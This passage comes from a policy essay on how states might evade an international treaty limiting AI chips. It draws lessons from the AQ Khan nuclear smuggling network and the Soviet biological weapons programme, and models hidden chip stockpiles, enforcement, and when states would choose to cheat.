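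In 1987 Iranian officials paid around $3 million for a set of designs in a Dubai hotel room, according to openDemocracy, and in 1993 Iran agreed to buy machines and parts. North Korea received about two dozen centrifuges, perhaps in exchange for missile technology. Libya ordered a complete plant with 10,000 centrifuges, which would have needed about a million parts, and also received a bomb design. A Malaysian factory made many of the parts and later said it had thought they were for the oil and gas industry. Khan may also have approached Iraq. A memo that inspectors found in 1995 describes an offer of a bomb design, which Iraq seems to have refused because it suspected a sting.

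Three known customers in about 16 years is a tiny market, but they paid a lot for unreliable goods. RUSI's *AQ Khan Redux?* (2023) reports that some of the equipment was so poor that Khan had to send replacements. The CIA believed he had charged Libya $100 million. When American officials put this figure to the Libyans, they said they thought it was $200 million. $100 million would buy the 1,600 smuggled H100s in the earlier examples. Governments that wanted a model as badly as Libya wanted a bomb would probably pay what smugglers charged.

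Libya got little for its money, since much of the equipment barely left its packing crates. RUSI mentions two explanations, that Khan could not easily sell the expertise to go with the machines and that the Libyan state was too weak to use them. A government that bought chips but had no researchers might fail in the same way. Iran and North Korea had stronger programmes and got much further, though they also bought many parts themselves on the world market.

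American and British intelligence recruited informers inside Khan's network. In October 2003 American and Italian officials seized five containers of centrifuge parts from the BBC China, a ship bound for Libya. That same month Iran, under pressure to explain its programme to international inspectors, revealed that it had foreign suppliers. Libya gave up its programme that December and disclosed what it had bought abroad. The Arms Control Association concluded that Khan's clients, rather than his government, brought him down. Chip smugglers who sold to governments would also risk exposure, because a state can give up its supplier in return for better treatment.

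Other governments had passed up earlier chances to stop Khan. American intelligence officials twice persuaded the Dutch not to arrest him, so that they could keep watching him. A Dutch court convicted him of espionage in his absence in 1983, but he won an appeal because he had never received a proper summons, and prosecutors could not serve him one in Pakistan. The United States cut off aid to Pakistan in 1979 over its enrichment plant, but imposed no serious sanctions after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan because it needed Pakistan's help. When Khan confessed on television in 2004, Pakistan's president pardoned him and put him under house arrest. A chip smuggler whose government was a useful ally might get similar protection.

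Chips would be harder to supply than centrifuges in one respect. A Malaysian machine shop could make centrifuge parts, but only a few factories can make advanced AI chips. A smuggling network would have to divert finished chips from those factories' customers, so the treaty's members would have far fewer places to watch.

### The Soviet biological weapons programme

Khan's customers bought what they couldn't make, but the Soviet Union relied largely on its own laboratories to break the Biological Weapons Convention. Leitenberg, in *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union*, describes how the United States announced the end of its own programme in November 1969 and then destroyed its stocks. Britain proposed a treaty banning such weapons worldwide, with a ban on research and provisions for on-site inspection. The United States and the Soviet Union dropped both when they negotiated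 the final text. Countries signed the convention in April 1972, a few months after the Soviet leadership had approved a massive expansion of its biological weapons programme.

The programme grew to between 40 and 50 facilities, many of them under Biopreparat, a supposedly civilian organization. Seven or eight of the programme's plants were ready to start making biological agents if a major war seemed likely, and together they could have begun producing thousands of tons within a year of the order.

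Distrust was probably one motive. After the American programme ended, the FBI and the US Army used a double agent to tell Moscow that the programme was secretly continuing. They ended this deception in mid-1971. According to the Bangor Daily News' *Book details Soviet plans for germ warfare* (2012), Leitenberg and his co-author Raymond Zilinskas think Soviet officials increased anthrax production because they wrongly believed that the Americans were doing the same. Leitenberg cautions that the Soviet documents he has seen, which date from 1986 to 1992, do not mention the deception. Soviet spies never found a secret American programme because none existed, but a government that expects its rival to cheat can take a failed search as a sign that the rival has hidden its programme well.

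Zilinskas (2016), in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia*, adds a domestic motive. Soviet biology had fallen behind, and scientists who wanted to bring genetic engineering to the country won support by stressing its military uses. If a treaty stopped most AI research, scientists who lost their funding would have a similar reason to take their ideas to a defence ministry.

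The West had some early grounds for suspicion in 1979, when anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people, but Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. The breakthrough came in October 1989, over 14 years after the treaty took effect, when the director of a major Soviet weapons laboratory defected to Britain. According to *Bioweapons from Russia*, in Issues in Science and Technology, the full scale of the programme emerged only through the defections of senior scientists in 1989 and 1992.

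The programme continued after it was discovered. Between May 1990 and July 1991, American and British leaders and officials pressed Moscow as many as 15 times to close it. Mikhail Gorbachev repeatedly denied that it existed, although Politburo papers show that he knew about it. Boris Yeltsin admitted to it in 1992 and promised to abolish it, but the two Western governments said that September that it was still running. They also had many other matters to settle with Moscow in these years, including the reunification of Germany. In the buyer's formula, the chance of getting caught eventually reached 100%, but the penalty stayed small.

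The case is strong evidence that a state may sign a ban and break it on a large scale. It is weaker evidence of how long an AI cluster could stay hidden, because the convention had no inspectors and a weapons laboratory can pass for a vaccine factory, while the MIRI draft has inspectors and a large cluster needs megawatts of power. Still, a project hidden for 14 years would have time for seven two-year training runs.

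### Chips that never reach the market

A government that planned to cheat could set chips aside before inspectors counted them. Scher (2025), in *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, warned that the United States and China might each divert some chips to a secret project and assign some of their top scientists to it. More notice of inspections would make this easier. Such a project would buy nothing from smugglers, so a treaty could eliminate the black market without stopping the project.

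MIRI guesses that 10,000 to 500,000 H100-equivalents would escape monitoring, a figure that comes from Scher, who stresses that nobody knows the real number. It includes chips hidden before the treaty and gaming cards modified for AI. If one state held all of these chips in one place, it could reach 10^26 FLOP in about four months with 10,000 H100-equivalents, or in less than three days with 500,000.

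Plan A estimates that governments could trace 98.5% of existing chips. Astral Codex Ten explains that each side could then be confident that the other had hidden no more than 1.5% of its stock. Of the 22 million H100-equivalents that existed at the end of 2025, 1.5% would be 330,000, which falls within Scher's range. But the forecasters' scenario has about 200 million by the start of 2029, and 1.5% of that is 3 million. Scher and colleagues point out that the danger comes from the absolute number of unmonitored chips, not their share of the total. A ban that began in 2029 could therefore be much less safe than one that began at the end of 2025, even if governments traced the same percentage of chips.

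One branch of the scenario follows a secret Chinese project with about 500,000 H100-equivalents, which would be 1.5% of China's stock if China owned about a sixth of the world's chips. The forecasters calculate that such a project would need more than a decade to reach an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself. The open race in the same scenario is only about a year from superintelligence when the pause begins. The forecasters attribute the difference to the number of chips, since about half of the world's 200 million H100-equivalents would be doing AI research in the open race, 200 times as many as the secret project has. The same shortage of chips would slow a secret project under the MIRI draft.

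Hidden chips also wear out. If they last about five years, as one commenter on Plan A assumed, a state with 100,000 would lose around 20,000 a year, though MIRI knows of no good estimates of how long they last. A state that began with its own stock would eventually have to buy replacements, make them despite factory inspections, or let the project shrink. Some state demand might therefore reach the black market only years after a ban began, when most ordinary dealers had left the trade.

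### Denial, rewards and force

MIRI proposes first to deny chips to states outside the treaty. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all of the advanced processors in AI chips, and the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of a machine essential for producing them. If the United States, China and their close allies all joined, the MIRI team thinks it would be virtually impossible for an outsider to make state-of-the-art chips. The outsider would have to rely on a shrinking stock and whatever smugglers could bring in.

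Countries that joined the agreement could use the members' computing clusters, under supervision, for approved purposes. Scher compares this to the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which most countries agreed not to acquire nuclear weapons in exchange for help with nuclear power. Richer members would also pay part of the cost of monitoring. These benefits might persuade a government to join if it mainly wants AI for its hospitals and businesses, and its companies would then no longer have a reason to buy from smugglers, but the benefits offer little to a government that wants a secret weapon.

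If rewards failed, members would turn to trade sanctions and visa bans, then to cyberattacks, and finally to seizing or destroying the hardware. A country that left the treaty would have 12 months to help put its large clusters out of use, and members could still attack any later project to build superintelligence.

The MIRI team cites North Korea and Iran as examples of how the world can treat states that break such rules, but neither example is very encouraging. North Korea built nuclear weapons despite sanctions that badly damaged its economy. The United States and Israel sabotaged Iran's centrifuges with the Stuxnet computer worm and bombed its nuclear sites in 2025, but Iran enriched thousands of kilograms of uranium between the two attacks. Israel had more success in 2007, when it bombed an unfinished reactor that North Korea had helped Syria build. An attack on a data center would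 also have to come before the training run finished.

Threats of force would be least credible against the states with the most chips to hide. MIRI imagines leaders so afraid of superintelligence that they would destroy another country's AI infrastructure even if that country saw the attack as grounds for retaliation. This threat is believable against a small state with a single data center. But the United States and China own most of the world's AI chips, and both have nuclear weapons. If either caught the other with a secret cluster, it might well protest, as Western governments did over the Soviet laboratories, or start a secret project of its own rather than attack.

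### Would a state risk its own destruction?

Scher's talk gives another reason why states might hold back. A misaligned superintelligence, one with goals its makers did not intend, would kill its owner along with everyone else, so unlike a nuclear weapon, it would not give its owner an advantage over rivals. A government that was sure of this would not want superintelligence or the chips to build it.

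Most governments would be unsure, and their choice would depend partly on what they expected from their rivals. As an illustration, count it as a gain of 1 for a government to build superintelligence first, a loss of 1 if a rival does, and a loss of 20 if superintelligence kills everyone. Let d be the chance that it kills everyone, whoever builds it, and r the chance that the rival will build it if this government doesn't. On average, building is worth (1 − d) − 20d, and holding back is worth −r·[(1 − d) + 20d]. The government does better by building if

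(1 − d)(1 + r) > 20·d·(1 − r)

| Chance that the rival builds it (r) | The government builds if the risk of extinction (d) is below |
|---|---|
| 0% | 5% |
| 50% | 13% |
| 90% | 49% |
| 100% | 100% |

Scher and colleagues report that many experts put the risk of extinction from future AI at around 10%. With these numbers, a government that accepted that estimate would hold back if it trusted its rival, but would build if it thought the rival had an even chance of cheating. Counting extinction as a larger loss would lower every threshold except the one for a rival that is certain to build, because holding back then makes no one safer. The self-destruction argument therefore works much better alongside inspections that both sides trust. Inspections catch cheating and reassure an honest government that its rival isn't secretly getting ahead.

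Scher and colleagues judged that in mid-2025 neither the American nor the Chinese government was worried enough about superintelligence to stop, and they expect each to assume the other is hiding chips. Some smaller countries might join only to avoid sanctions or to use the members' computers, without accepting that superintelligence is dangerous. The states that still wanted illegal chips would tend to be the ones least worried about what they were building.

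In the online discussion of Plan A, one commenter was less worried about secret state projects, arguing that governments frightened enough to accept such a plan would not want to cheat. The commenter also found it hard to see who else could run a project with 100,000 hidden chips. The commenter put the chance that espionage would expose a secret project above 70% if governments also dismantled the factories that make advanced chips, and expected bombing to follow. Another participant replied that fear would not remove the temptation to cheat, because two rivals who both thought AI very dangerous would agree on a lower limit but could each still gain an advantage by exceeding it. The first commenter answered that countries sometimes keep their word even when doing so hurts them.

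The 70% figure is a guess, but it is plausible for a project that large. With cooling, 100,000 H100s would use about 160 megawatts, so foreign governments could find the site by satellite even if every engineer stayed loyal. Splitting the chips between ten sites would make each site less conspicuous, but more people would know about the project, and any of them might defect, as the Soviet scientists did. A government that needed only 1,600 chips would be much harder to catch, and it could probably find that many in its own data centers without buying from smugglers.
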